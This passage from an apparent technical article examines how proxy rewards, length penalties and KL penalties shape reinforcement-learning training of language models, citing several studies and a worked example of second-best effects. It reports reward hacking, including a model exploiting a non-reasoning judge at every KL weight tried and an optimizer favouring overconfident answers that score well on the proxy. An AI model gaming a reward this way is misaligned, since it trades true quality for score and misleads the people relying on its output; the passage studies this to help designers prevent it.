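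The theory assumes exact gradients and a single prompt, so Shang and colleagues also tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt came with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One proxy gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, the model could end up learning only that one under partial credit but both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both proxies tended to work. In some exceptions, the model learned both requirements under partial credit but not under the all-or-nothing reward.

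Mistral's developers saw a similar result on programming problems. When they rewarded the share of tests passed instead of using an all-or-nothing reward, they discarded only a third as much training data, but the final score on a coding benchmark was 2% lower.

### Correcting one distortion at a time

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an optimum requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, it is in general no longer best to satisfy the others. Removing one distortion while another remains can therefore make things better or worse.

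Suppose a proxy for the quality of an assistant's answers adds 4 points for length and 6 for overconfidence. A long, overconfident answer is especially bad because it makes more false claims.

| Answer | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 6 | 6 |
| Long and careful | 4 | 8 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 7 |
| Long and overconfident | −4 | 6 |

An unrestricted optimizer gives the long, careful answer, which has a true value of 4. The designer notices that answers are too long and bans long ones. The ban still allows the best answer, which is short and careful, but the optimizer now gives the short, overconfident answer, which has a true value of 1. Banning only overconfident answers changes nothing, because the optimizer already gives a careful one. The optimizer gives the best answer only when both bans are in place.

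A length penalty has had opposite effects in two training recipes. In DAPO, penalizing responses that came close to the maximum length raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. *JustRL* (2025) added the same kind of penalty to a simpler recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. Also adding a checker that rejected fewer correct answers, which should have made the proxy more accurate, lowered the model's accuracy further, to 45%. The developers suspect that the penalty pushed the model towards short responses before it had found out what worked. DAPO's model was about 20 times larger and its recipe differed in other ways, so a designer should test a restriction in the recipe that will use it.

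### Choosing the strength without true reward

Many experiments in earlier sections, including those by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, used true reward to choose the strength of a restriction. Their results show what a restriction can achieve at its best setting, so a designer who has to guess the setting should expect less.

The nominal weight of a KL penalty can also be misleading, so a designer should check how far the policy actually moves. Shah and colleagues compared ways of adding the penalty to training. One common estimate of the divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over sampled outputs. Differentiating this estimate directly, with the samples treated as fixed, gives the average of ∇log π(y), whose expected value is zero because probabilities sum to 1. The penalty then adds noise but does not pull the policy back, whatever its weight. Subtracting the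 same estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, and training was stable. A second common estimate, also subtracted from the reward, caused partial or complete collapse at every weight tested from 0.05 to 1.

The most direct substitute for true reward is human ratings of outputs from several settings, but detecting small differences takes many ratings. A designer needs about 1,600 independent comparisons for each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two win rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. On checkable tasks, a held-out test that the policy cannot tamper with costs much less.

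Other measurements can narrow the range without locating the peak:

- **Correlation under the base policy.** The penalty weight of Laidlaw and colleagues is proportional to √(1 − r²) for a correlation of r. If 100 rated outputs give r = 0.95, the 95% confidence interval for normally distributed scores runs from about 0.93 to 0.97, which changes the weight by only about a fifth either way. The sample can still miss a rare error, as in the earlier example of the harmful answer.
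- **Amount of preference data.** In the model of Aouad and colleagues, 10,000 comparisons support at most 9.9 nats of useful KL divergence. True value may peak much earlier.
- **Accuracy of the reward model.** Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward, as judged by a separate reward model, stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. This held even for a measure that ignored errors unlikely to affect training.

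When true value has a peak but its position is uncertain, the laws of Gao and colleagues imply that it is better to stop short of the estimated peak. Suppose the designer's estimate of the best distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) is equally likely to be half or twice the correct value. Going as far as the estimate achieves on average 38% of the peak gain for best-of-n and 73% for reinforcement learning, while stopping at 60% of the estimated distance achieves 73% and 82%. If true value rises throughout the range, as it often does with an accurate checker, stopping early only loses value.

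Sensitivity to the setting varies widely between tasks. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) varied a limit on KL divergence in ten domains. In most of them, performance stayed flat or fell steadily as the limit loosened, so a tight limit was a safe default, but one puzzle needed a looser one. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that a heavier KL penalty generally raised the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeded but could slightly lower the chance that a single attempt did, so the best weight depends on which of these matters more. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used a model's own certainty as the reward and found that a weight of 0.005 moderately reduced the collapse of a small model.

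Sometimes a KL penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking at any weight tried. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at all five weights.
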